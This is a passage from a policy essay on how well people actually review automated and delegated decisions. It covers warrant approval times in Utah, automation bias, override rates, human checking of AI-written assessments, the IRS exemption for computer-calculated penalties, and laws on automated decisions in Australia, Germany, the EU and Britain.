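Because of the inspectors' lawsuit, a government employee now has to examine each carcass, which FSIS's first design did not require. A judge can fairly easily establish whether an inspector stood at the end of the line, but has much more trouble deciding whether a third of a second was enough time to examine a bird. *Glickman* called for close attention and a critical appraisal but did not specify how long either should take. FSIS notes that the poultry statute does not limit line speed. Its notice proposing the faster speed cites *Glickman* for the agency's duty to inspect each bird.

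The compromise may also be a poor use of an inspector. If the department is right that bacteria are the main danger, an inspector who glances at 84,000 birds in an eight-hour shift might protect consumers better by testing samples and checking the plant's equipment. In 2001, GAO recommended that Congress give the department clear authority to change its inspections, which would have let legislators decide the matter openly. The poultry statute still requires inspection of "each bird processed".

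In this case a plant worker, rather than a machine, took over the sorting. The worker's employer profits when a carcass passes, which is a reason for distrust that would not apply in the same way to software run by a welfare office. Relying on people also limited the speed of the work, because plants with waivers considered how many trained employees they had to sort carcasses when choosing how fast to run. Software would largely remove that limit.

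The reasoning in *Glickman* would probably apply here too. If a statute requires an official to decide each claim, an official who only monitors the software is in the same position as the umpire. *Veneman* suggests that an agency might respond by having a caseworker look briefly at every claim after the software has sorted them. That might satisfy a law that requires only a personal examination, but if the law requires enough time to reach a different result, the claimant's lawyer could measure whether the caseworker had it.

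## How closely people review what they are asked to approve

An inspector on a fast poultry line must check each bird in a third of a second, but most officials who approve other people's work can take longer. The best measurement of how long they take comes from American judges reviewing police requests, with no AI involved.

### Search warrants in Utah

Police who want a search warrant must give a judge a sworn statement, called an affidavit, that shows "probable cause", which is roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. The judge reads the affidavit and decides whether to issue the warrant. The person whose home or phone the police want to search takes no part.

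Officers in Utah file warrant applications through an electronic system that records when a judge opens each one and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, filed by more than 3,200 officers and reviewed by nearly 120 judges.

Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and about one approval in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved over 93% of applications on the first submission and over 98% eventually, after officers revised and resubmitted some. Including applications that officers withdrew before a decision lowers these rates to about 90% and 97%.

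The median affidavit in an approved case had 979 words, which would take about four minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average adult's speed for English nonfiction. Judges probably read faster, but many approvals came too quickly for them to have read the affidavit even at 650 words a minute, about the speed of scanning a page for a particular word. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

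One explanation for the quick approvals, from judges who saw the early results, was that many applications ask for a blood test from a suspected drunk driver and are nearly identical. When the researchers removed these applications, the median approval time rose by only 21 seconds, to just over three minutes. Discounting standard wording, near-duplicates and resubmissions also changed the overall results little.

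Utah's judiciary disputes the study. It said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). That average is compatible with the study's median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews can pull an average far above the median. The study's own average was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. Some of the long times may include time not spent reviewing, because the clock keeps running if a judge opens an affidavit and then goes to lunch.

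The electronic system is probably not the cause of the speed. Researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985, and the median proceeding lasted two minutes and twelve seconds.

### Why a 98% approval rate is ambiguous

Police officers learn what judges expect and have good reason to submit only applications that will pass. If 98 applications in 100 eventually meet the legal standard, a careful judge will approve 98. Nobody knows how many of Utah's applications met it, because the researchers could not assess the merits of 33,000 applications and the state had not kept the affidavits that judges turned down.

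Judges in these records took a median of almost seven minutes to deny a warrant application and less than three to approve one. Denials could in theory be quicker, because a judge can refuse a warrant over one missing element but must find all of them to approve it. The times suggest that judges expect to approve and slow down when something looks wrong. That is a form of scrutiny, and de Figueiredo and colleagues reject the idea that the judges are simply rubber-stamping applications.

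Even within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved less than 80%. If they were seeing similar applications, they could not all have been applying the standard correctly. However, several officers said that police often held an application back until a judge they preferred came on shift, so the judges may not have been seeing similar applications.

The most direct evidence of poor review comes from a small random sample of approved warrants that the researchers read closely. Some were unconstitutionally vague, some relied on uncorroborated claims, and some contained important errors that the judge had missed.

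Maximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, notes that it does not attribute these failures to bad judges. A judge reviewing a warrant hears only one side, deals with the same officers repeatedly, and has other cases waiting. A caseworker who approves a program's proposed refusals is in much the same position, with less legal training and far less independence. So if an office's caseworkers hardly ever disagree with the software, the software may not be the only cause.

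### Green's two claims

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of algorithms. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive and the manuals for risk scores that American courts use, stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight. Green found the documents by searching, and ten of the 41 concern American risk scores that were already controversial, so the counts do not describe all such policies.

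He first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Agencies can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding token human review. He thinks giving officials real discretion does not solve the problem, because they often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from a defendant's risk score, they often do so to detain someone whose score supported release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

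Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually say the reviewer should understand the system. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors.

Green supports his second claim, that the human requirement legitimises bad systems, with cases. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court then upheld a man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the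 same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway, courts have no reason to use it.

The requirement also provides someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies that supplied the system blamed its users. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined.

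Green has much more evidence for the first claim than for the second, that human oversight legitimises bad systems. To support the second, we would need to know whether governments would have rejected these systems if nobody had promised a human reviewer, and a handful of cases cannot establish that. The Detroit police might well have bought facial recognition anyway. The cases show how officials and vendors use the human reviewer once something has gone wrong, and Green thinks this would be harmful even if the reviewers were reliable. He would require agencies to justify a system publicly before using it, with evidence that any human review works.

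### How a reviewer comes to agree

Suppose the welfare office's software has again counted a one-off payment as regular income and proposed a refusal, and the caseworker reads the proposal before the bank statements. She then starts from "refuse" and looks for a reason to change it, instead of working out whether the claimant qualifies. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer *anchoring*. A machine's answer can also change which facts seem important. Judges, law students and members of the public who took part in experiments with imaginary bail and sentencing cases gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk score. Green reports that people can do better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

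Automation bias adds to this and produces two kinds of mistake. If the software raises no warning about the payment, the caseworker may never look into it, which researchers call an error of omission. If she sees on the bank statement that the payment came only once but still accepts the software's figure, she commits an error of commission. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

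Her workload also makes her more likely to approve the refusal. Approving it takes one click, while overturning it means finding the right entry, recalculating the income and perhaps phoning the claimant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

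A caseworker who spends a year or two approving automated calculations may also become worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to supervise the machine, which is harder than the original task. The staff also get less practice, so a caseworker who rarely calculates anyone's income will take longer to notice a wrong calculation.

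Disagreeing with a computer's recommendation can also be risky for the official personally. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse, and it has required staff to justify certain overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Many overrides are mistakes, so the county has reason to check them, but agreeing with the tool requires neither step. An official who follows the tool can also blame it if the decision turns out badly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice in order to limit their own responsibility.

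Following a machine's recommendation can be risky for an official, as the Detroit officers discovered. Bail judges may have more to fear from accepting a recommendation to release someone than from rejecting it, because newspapers will name them if the defendant commits a murder. This could help explain why they so often detain people the tool recommends releasing. Where improper payments are penalised, as in American food assistance, caseworkers have little to fear from approving a refusal.

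### Experiments that complicate the picture

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands comparing how far people followed a prediction from an algorithm and the same prediction from a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the three. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

In the second experiment, participants also followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype about the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It is a serious problem for human review, because a reviewer who overrides only the advice that surprises her will not correct a system's biases when she shares them. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a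 national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert.

These experiments are evidence against a special tendency to defer to machines, but they don't show that officials review proposals well. People who defer to an algorithm no more than to an expert may still defer too much to both, just as the Utah judges seem to have deferred too much to police officers.

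*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a similar sample of the general public. The cadets understood AI's abilities more accurately and were less prone to automation bias. The researchers credit training in decision-making and in AI, but the cadets may have differed from the public before they enrolled, and none of them was reviewing targets in combat.

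According to *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of waiting times in food assistance, a randomised trial found that an accurate chatbot can help caseworkers answer factual questions. The quality of the advice may matter more than how closely the reviewer checks it.

Allegheny County provides the best example of staff catching mistakes in real work. A technical fault caused its screening tool to show some wrong scores, and a 2020 evaluation found that staff had overridden many of them. Green mentions this as an exception to the general pattern. The staff had other information about each family, such as what the caller had told them, so they had reason to doubt a score that looked odd.

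In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that, with longer use, people came to rely more heavily on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. If this holds in government offices, a short trial with fresh, attentive staff will make human review look better than it will be a year later. The Utah records fit this pattern, since judges spent about 13 seconds less on a warrant for each year on the bench, although some of that may be skill.

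The evidence as a whole supports a narrower claim than Green's. People catch a machine's errors when they have independent information, know that errors are likely and can correct them easily. An office that uses software to get through a backlog is unlikely to maintain these conditions for long, because each takes staff time.

### What override rates can reveal

The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to measure how often they change or reject the system's recommendations, called the *override rate*. In public systems it can be very low. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in less than 1% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use the RisCanvi tool to estimate a prisoner's risk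 of reoffending, and they reportedly depart from its result in about 3% of cases.

These low override rates are ambiguous in the same way as high approval rates for warrants, so they don't prove rubber-stamping. Some regulators would still treat them as a warning. Green cites guidance from European data protection authorities and the British regulator that a system's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often.

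Suppose three welfare offices each receive 1,000 proposed refusals from their software, and the caseworkers in each office overturn 20. All three have an override rate of 2%.

| | Wrong refusals proposed | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Office C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

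Office A's caseworkers are excellent. Those in Office B miss nine out of ten mistakes, and those in Office C would do less harm if they approved everything. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the offices apart. She would also need to know how often the software is wrong and which cases the caseworkers changed. To find out, an office can have experienced staff decide a sample of claims again from the beginning, or it can place cases with known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real ones.

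The Polish and Catalan figures are also hard to interpret because staff supply many of the answers that the program uses to calculate a score. A clerk who disagrees with a likely result can change an answer instead of overriding the score. The override rate doesn't include these changes, so staff may have had more influence than the figures suggest. They may also have been less inclined to question a score they had helped produce.

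Raising the override rate is not a sensible goal either. The American judges who overrode release recommendations did so often, and many of their overrides were harmful. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to correct it constantly, they should improve it or stop using it. This is right about errors that follow a pattern. Once an office knows that its software miscounts one-off payments, it should fix the software rather than ask caseworkers to catch the same mistake 200 times. But the office still needs someone who can override the result in cases that nobody foresaw, even if she seldom has to.

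A very low override rate is still a good reason to investigate, and an office can judge it by comparing it with an error rate. If the office's own audits show that 10% of proposed refusals are wrong but caseworkers overturn only 1% of all proposed refusals, the caseworkers are missing at least nine-tenths of the mistakes.

### Reviewing work that the system has written

Most of this research concerns systems that produce a score, a label or a match. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise a case file, weigh the evidence and write the recommendation. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that for many of these tasks the idea of human review is incoherent. The paper is about British policing, and as of July 2026 it was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

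Older, narrower systems, such as a tool that scores a suspect's risk of reoffending, do one defined task, and their developers can measure how often they are wrong. The officer using such a tool has a different job. She adds information the tool lacks, such as a recent change in the suspect's life, and decides whether the score makes sense in that light. She does not check its calculations.

When a general-purpose model writes the whole assessment, it does the officer's job. To find a mistake in its reasoning, she has to already know the correct analysis or work it out herself. Either the draft is redundant or she has done the work it was supposed to save her. The agency therefore has to give up some of the saving or some of the human judgment.

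Relins and Birks argue that the quality of a colleague's reasoning is some guide to the quality of the conclusion, so a senior lawyer can check a junior's memo without repeating all the research. They say this fails for a language model, which writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. They cite experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and other studies that found the reasons a model gives for an answer often don't reflect what produced it. An officer who finds a model's explanation convincing has therefore learned little about whether the assessment is correct.

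The more damaging objection is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If the model writes that a witness saw a blue van at 9.40 and links to the page of the statement, the officer can confirm it in seconds, though she might have needed an hour to find that page herself. Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to scrutinise the result. So the dilemma applies only where checking the answer takes about as much work as doing the task.

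Omissions are the clearest example, because a summary of a 300-page file can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one letter that explains the case. The officer cannot tell from the summary that the letter is missing, and none of its links lead to it. Relins and Birks also point to tests of AI-written code, which people can check automatically. Code that passed the checks was often still unfit for use, so even good checks may cover only part of what matters.

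They also overstate the contrast with older systems. They call human oversight of narrow tools workable, but the evidence Green collected is largely about narrow tools, including risk scores and facial recognition, and it shows people overseeing them badly. If Green is right, human oversight was already weak, and general-purpose AI makes it worse.

The welfare office can put rough numbers on the trade-off. Suppose a caseworker needs an hour to read a file and decide the claim herself, and ten minutes to check each fact in an AI-written assessment against the page it cites. If the office checks the facts in nine claims out of ten and decides the tenth from scratch, the average is 15 minutes per claim:

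(9 × 10 + 1 × 60) ÷ 10 = 15

The office saves three-quarters of the time and its caseworkers still do real review, so the two goals are compatible. The office will catch most invented or misread facts, and it will learn from the claims it decides from scratch how often the software leaves out something important. Deciding those claims also keeps the caseworkers in practice.

But for nine claimants out of ten, the review is less thorough than it looks. If the software ignored a claimant's letter about the one-off payment, the caseworker who checks the cited facts will probably never learn that the letter exists. In the NEH case, nobody opened the whaling museum's application, though it would have taken only a few minutes, so even the ten-minute check depends on managers insisting on it. An office that only wants fewer errors overall may find this good enough. But if the law requires meaningful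 human involvement in every refusal, the claimant could fairly object that the person who approved her refusal lacked the information to decide otherwise.

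## When the rule exempts decisions made wholly by machine

In the earlier examples, agencies kept a person in the process but gave that person less to do. One American tax law gives an agency a reason to leave people out altogether. It requires a supervisor to approve a penalty that an employee proposes, but exempts a penalty that a computer calculates automatically.

Congress passed section 6751(b) of the tax code in 1998 to stop agents of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, from threatening people with unjustified penalties to make them settle. The Senate Finance Committee wrote that penalties should be imposed only where appropriate and "not as a bargaining chip", as the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2023) recounts. The section bars the IRS from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the individual who made the initial determination,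 or a designated higher official, has "personally approved (in writing)" that determination. It exempts some penalties by name, mainly those for filing or paying late, and also exempts "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

An agent usually proposes a penalty in a "30-day letter", which gives the taxpayer a chance to object. If the IRS still wants the penalty, it sends a notice of deficiency, and the taxpayer has 90 days to ask the Tax Court, a specialist federal court, to review it. Finally, the IRS assesses the penalty, which means it formally records the debt so that it can collect it.

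### How the approval rule gained force

The statute does not say when the supervisor has to approve. In *Graev v. Commissioner* (2016), a majority of the Tax Court held that approval could come any time before assessment. But assessment follows the court's decision, so a taxpayer could not object in court that the approval was missing, because the IRS might still obtain it later. After the court's decision, the supervisor would have no power to refuse.

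In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reading. The judges held that a supervisor must approve the penalty while she can still refuse, which in such cases means no later than when the IRS issues the notice of deficiency. They also required the IRS to prove that it had the approval. The Tax Court adopted the *Chai* rule the same year, and it will not uphold a penalty that lacks the required approval.

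Few reserved-decision rules put the affected person in such a strong position. A taxpayer can ask the IRS for one document and compare its date with the date on the notice. If the document is missing, he keeps the money, so he has good reason to ask. By contrast, the stockyard agents in *Morgan* had to find out what the Secretary of Agriculture had read and thought, and someone who buys a chicken doesn't know how long an inspector looked at it.

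Taxpayers then argued for earlier deadlines, and the Tax Court agreed. By 2020 the court required approval before the IRS formally told a taxpayer that it had decided to assert a penalty. *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), written for the government, describes how this affected Stanley and Zmira Battat. An agent found that the couple had underpaid their tax by more than $1.7 million, and in November 2011 she sent them a letter proposing a 20% penalty. Her acting supervisor approved the penalty in writing ten days later. In 2021 the Tax Court threw it out because the approval came after the letter. The court reinstated the penalty only because the Eleventh Circuit rejected that deadline in another case in 2022.

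The Ninth, Tenth and Fifth Circuits have also rejected the earlier deadline. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Fifth Circuit case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026). The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, had issued regulations in December 2024 that allow approval up to the day the notice of deficiency goes out.

The law firm Latham & Watkins describes nearly a decade of disputes over the section in *Treasury Finalizes Controversial Regulations on IRS Penalty Oversight but Debate Continues*. In 2023, the Treasury complained that the Tax Court had repeatedly removed penalties without any sign that they were improper, by retroactively applying deadlines the court had created. In one case, the judge called a taxpayer's fraud "evident" and indicated that he would normally have upheld the fraud penalty, but the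 IRS lost the penalty because it had missed the approval deadline.

The Treasury added that the Tax Court had found no evidence of bargaining in any of the cases where it struck out a penalty for this reason. The rule may still be necessary, since an agent who needs a supervisor's approval has less reason to bluff, and a threat made over the telephone leaves little trace. But the cases do show that the remedy is crude, because a late approval invalidates a deserved penalty as well as one an agent raised as a bluff.

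The remedy also does not make the supervisor think. In a case involving a company called CSC, the IRS asserted a penalty of $45,584,000, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written supervisory approval requirement for penalty*. CSC argued that the supervisor had not made a reasoned decision because he or she had ignored a possible defence. The Tax Court rejected this argument in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Supervisory Approval for Substantial Underpayment Penalty Properly Secured* (2025). Under the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), the approval needs no signature or particular words, and a supervisor can give it by signing a cover memo. Courts can therefore enforce the existence and date of an approval far more easily than its quality.

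### Two penalties without a supervisor

The exemption for computers is valuable to the IRS because the agency can lose a penalty over a missing approval. The Tax Court had already applied the exemption in unpublished orders to a common penalty for understating income tax. In February 2019 it did so in a published opinion, *Walquist v. Commissioner*, which Tax Notes reproduces in *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019).

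Craig and Maria Walquist reported about $94,000 of income for 2014 and then subtracted most of it as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", a deduction that does not exist. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment benefit, which an IRS computer noticed when it compared their return with other records. In July 2017 the IRS's software sent them a 30-day letter. The penalty applies when someone understates their tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater, and the rate is 20%. The software put the missing tax at $13,832:

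$13,832 × 20% = $2,766.40

The Walquists did not reply. Five weeks later the software issued a notice of deficiency with the same penalty, which no human examiner had reviewed.

Judge Albert Lauber held that the penalty was exempt. He could hardly think of a penalty that would qualify if one calculated and issued entirely by a program did not. No agent had proposed it, so no one could have used it as a bargaining chip. Lauber quoted *King Lear*, "that way madness lies," about applying the approval rule, because the court would then have to work out who was the computer's "immediate supervisor."

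Sixteen days later, in *ATL & Sons Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court applied the exemption to a small company that had filed a return almost six months late. The penalty was $195 a month for each of its two shareholders, or $2,340 for six months. The company seemed to argue that the penalty could not be automatic, because the law excuses a late return if there was "reasonable cause". Judge David Gustafson replied that the taxpayer has to raise that excuse. The IRS can calculate the penalty from facts it already has, and most penalties Congress exempted by name allow similar excuses.

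These rulings rest partly on the idea that a fixed formula leaves a supervisor nothing to judge. That is convincing for ATL & Sons, where anyone who knew the number of shareholders and the two dates would get the same answer. Reviewing every such penalty would also take a lot of time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Clarify That Supervisory Approval Is Required Under IRC § 6751(b)* reports that the IRS imposed 38.2 million penalties in connection with income tax on individuals, estates and trusts in fiscal year 2023. More than 98% were of four kinds that it generally imposes electronically. At one minute per penalty, reviewing all 38.2 million would take about 640,000 hours. Most were of kinds that Congress had exempted by name, so the general exemption for computers affects a much smaller number.

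In *Walquist* the software applied the penalty formula correctly, but to the wrong amount of tax. It had calculated tax on everything that employers and others had reported paying the couple, without allowing for the income that remained on their return after the false deduction. After the couple went to court, the IRS cut the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444. A busy supervisor might have approved the higher figure anyway. But a formula removes the need for judgment only if its inputs are right, and nobody had checked them before the notice went out.

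### What happens when the taxpayer replies

If the Walquists had answered the first letter, an examiner would have considered what they said. According to the IRS's internal manual, a supervisor would then have had to approve the penalty if their answer challenged it or the tax behind it. The 2024 regulations adopt the same approach, and the outcome depends on what both sides do after the computer's letter:

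| After the computer proposes a penalty | Does a supervisor have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer does not reply | No |
| The taxpayer asks only for more time | No |
| The taxpayer challenges it, and an employee considers the challenge | Yes |
| The taxpayer challenges it, and no employee considers the challenge | No |

The last two rows show that the rule gives the IRS a reason not to read taxpayers' letters. Once an employee reads a letter, the IRS needs a supervisor's approval and can lose the penalty by getting it too late. Neither applies if nobody reads the letter. A commenter on the draft regulations warned that the IRS might ignore letters and impose penalties anyway. The Treasury answered that its policy of giving full and fair consideration to taxpayers' evidence should prevent this, and that the handling of letters was outside the scope of the regulations. It added that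 if no employee had made the decision, there would be no supervisor to approve it.

The answer is logical, but it leaves taxpayers relying on IRS policy where the approval rule doesn't apply. Those who don't reply to the letter get no human review, and they are likely to include people who have moved or cannot understand it.

None of this proves that the IRS automated its penalties to avoid supervisors. Software that handles routine cases saves staff time with or without an approval rule, and Congress plainly meant to exempt some of that work. The incentive matters more when an agency decides whether to add a person to a process that already runs without one. An IRS manager who wanted an examiner to briefly check each case before the notice went out would have to consider whether the check made the penalty subject to approval.

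The IRS avoids the approval duty in section 6751(b) by having no reviewer, whereas an organisation can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token one. In both cases, changing who takes part can change the organisation's legal duties, even if the decision and its effect on the person stay the same.

### Penalties that require judgment

The exemption is hardest to defend for negligence. The tax code imposes a 20% penalty on people who underpay through carelessness, and whether someone was careless depends on what they did and why. An IRS program treated people as negligent if, two years in a row, they left out income that others had reported to the IRS. Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate and head of the independent office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, objected to automating the penalty in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Administrative Policy and Recent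 Litigation Weaken Supervisory Approval Requirement for Penalties*.

That pattern may be a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't establish negligence. A bank might have sent the forms to an old address both times. Olson complained that the IRS considered such facts only after the taxpayer challenged the penalty, which put the work of correcting the mistake on someone who might have acted in good faith. She wanted Congress to require a supervisor's approval for every negligence penalty.

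She also cited her office's 2013 study of self-employed people who had received accuracy penalties. Those who received them by default, or who appealed, complied less with tax law for years afterwards. Olson thought automatic penalties might make people behave worse because they felt the IRS had already judged them dishonest. The comparison can't establish this, since people who ignore letters from the IRS may have been less likely to comply anyway.

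The Tax Court expressly left the negligence question open in *ATL & Sons*. The Treasury's definition appears to resolve it in the IRS's favour, because a penalty counts as automatically calculated if a program generates the notice proposing it, whatever the penalty is for. When commenters objected that some penalties should never be exempt, the Treasury replied that they were asking whether the IRS should automate those penalties, which was a separate issue.

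In 1998 it was reasonable to assume that a penalty calculated by computer involved little more than arithmetic, but it no longer is. If the IRS used a language model to read a taxpayer's records, decide that he had been careless and send him a notice, the model would be making the kind of judgment that Congress wanted supervisors to check. Yet the Treasury's definition would seem to exempt the penalty. The taxpayer could argue that the model had not "calculated" anything in the ordinary sense, and he might win. Congress could have avoided the problem by exempting penalties that follow from a few recorded facts, whether a person or a computer works them out.

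### The bill in Congress

The Treasury's regulations could face a challenge. They rest partly on its general power to make "needful" tax rules, and The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 the Court of Federal Claims rejected the Treasury's reliance on that power in a case about a different regulation. If a court struck down the regulations' definition of automatic penalties, the exemption would survive because it is in the statute.

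On 1 December 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025) to strengthen the approval rule. The bill would require a supervisor to approve a penalty before the IRS sent the taxpayer anything in writing about it, and it defines the supervisor as the person to whom the employee reports. Its sponsor, Glenn Grothman, complained that the Treasury had let too many other officials approve penalties, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Fines' Supervisory Review Blessed by Bipartisan House Vote* (2025). The bill went to the Senate the next day, and Congress Docket's *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025) listed no further action as of June 2026.

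The bill would restore much of the protection that taxpayers lost in the appeals courts, but it leaves the exemption for computers unchanged. Its earlier deadline for a supervisor's approval would make the IRS more likely to lose penalties that employees propose, so the exemption would become more valuable to the agency. If a taxpayer challenged a computer's letter and an employee considered the challenge, the penalty would need a supervisor's approval from before the first letter, which the computer had already sent. Unless the courts found a way around this, the IRS could lose the penalty if an employee considered the challenge but keep it if nobody did.

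## When governments relax the rule openly, and when they restore it

Congress wrote the exemption for computer-calculated penalties into the tax code, where taxpayers can read it and lawmakers can debate it. Any legislature that finds a human step too burdensome can likewise specify which decisions a machine may make and under what conditions. An agency with that permission has no reason to pretend that a person reviewed its decisions. The claimant's protection then depends on the conditions, which vary widely.

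### Three ways to write the permission

Australia's social security law gives very broad permission for automated decisions. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the responsible department, arrange for computer programs to make any decision the Secretary could make under that law. The program's output then counts as the Secretary's own decision, so lawyers call the section a *deeming clause*. The Migration Act has a similar clause for the immigration minister's decisions.

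A deeming clause prevents the problem in *Pintarich*, where the tax office could disown its computer's letter because no official had reached a conclusion. If software refuses a claim under such a clause, the claimant can appeal as though an official had refused it. But section 6A neither limits which decisions software may make nor sets a standard of accuracy. The Migration Act lets the minister replace a computer's decision with one better for the applicant if the program was not working correctly, but few applicants could tell whether it was.

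Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no latitude in judging whether a legal term applies. A fixed fee could meet this test, but a choice between several deserving grant applicants could not.

Section 35a restrains agencies more than it restrains the legislature, which can pass a looser rule for a particular field and has done so for benefits. The German social code lets an authority automate a decision, including a discretionary one, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. However, the authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss, such as an explanation of a one-off payment. German tax law uses a similar test, and a taxpayer can bring in an official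 by writing a comment in a designated box on the return. At the IRS, by contrast, a taxpayer's letter triggers a supervisor's approval only if an employee considers the letter.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act lets lawmakers drop the two-person check of biometric matches for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they find it disproportionate. Even then, other articles forbid the police to take a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of a match alone, so at least one person has to be involved. Where the two-person rule does apply, the checks may still be light, because Recital 73 allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that recording both checks in the system's logs could be enough.

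The German test is the better guide to where software can replace an official, because it depends on whether the decision requires judgment. The exception in Article 14(5) depends on which authority is deciding, and it covers authorities that can arrest or deport someone over a mistaken match. The practical argument for the exception is that a border post checking thousands of travellers may not have two trained officers for each match. But the Act doesn't specify how a legislature should decide what is "disproportionate", so a shortage of staff could become a sufficient reason. A country could combine the German limits with a deeming clause, which separately determines who is responsible for the result.

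### Britain reverses the default

British law followed Article 22 of the GDPR until 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now automate a decision with serious effects if it tells the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

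A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, including health records. A decision that uses such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. The welfare office would therefore need legal authority to let software refuse disability claims, but it could rely on the safeguards for a benefit that depends only on income.

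The Act also makes it harder to get around the law with token review, because it treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". But a minister can make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, specifying whether particular arrangements count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to set a minimum time for reviews, or to declare a brief glance sufficient.

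The rules for the intelligence services are much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision would fall outside this definition if an analyst could override it, even if she never overrode any, so the statute is an unusually clear example of a law that accepts rubber-stamping. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but unlike the intelligence services, they must then have the decision reconsidered, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

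*New AI law* (2025), by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the aim of these and related provisions as a more favourable regime for innovation. While Parliament was considering the change, campaign groups including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group objected that it removed a protection that applied before a decision and left people to contest the result afterwards. This is a serious problem for benefit claimants, who may have no money while they do so. But the new definition may protect some people better, because under the old law an organisation could add a token reviewer, claim to be outside Article 22, and offer none of the safeguards.

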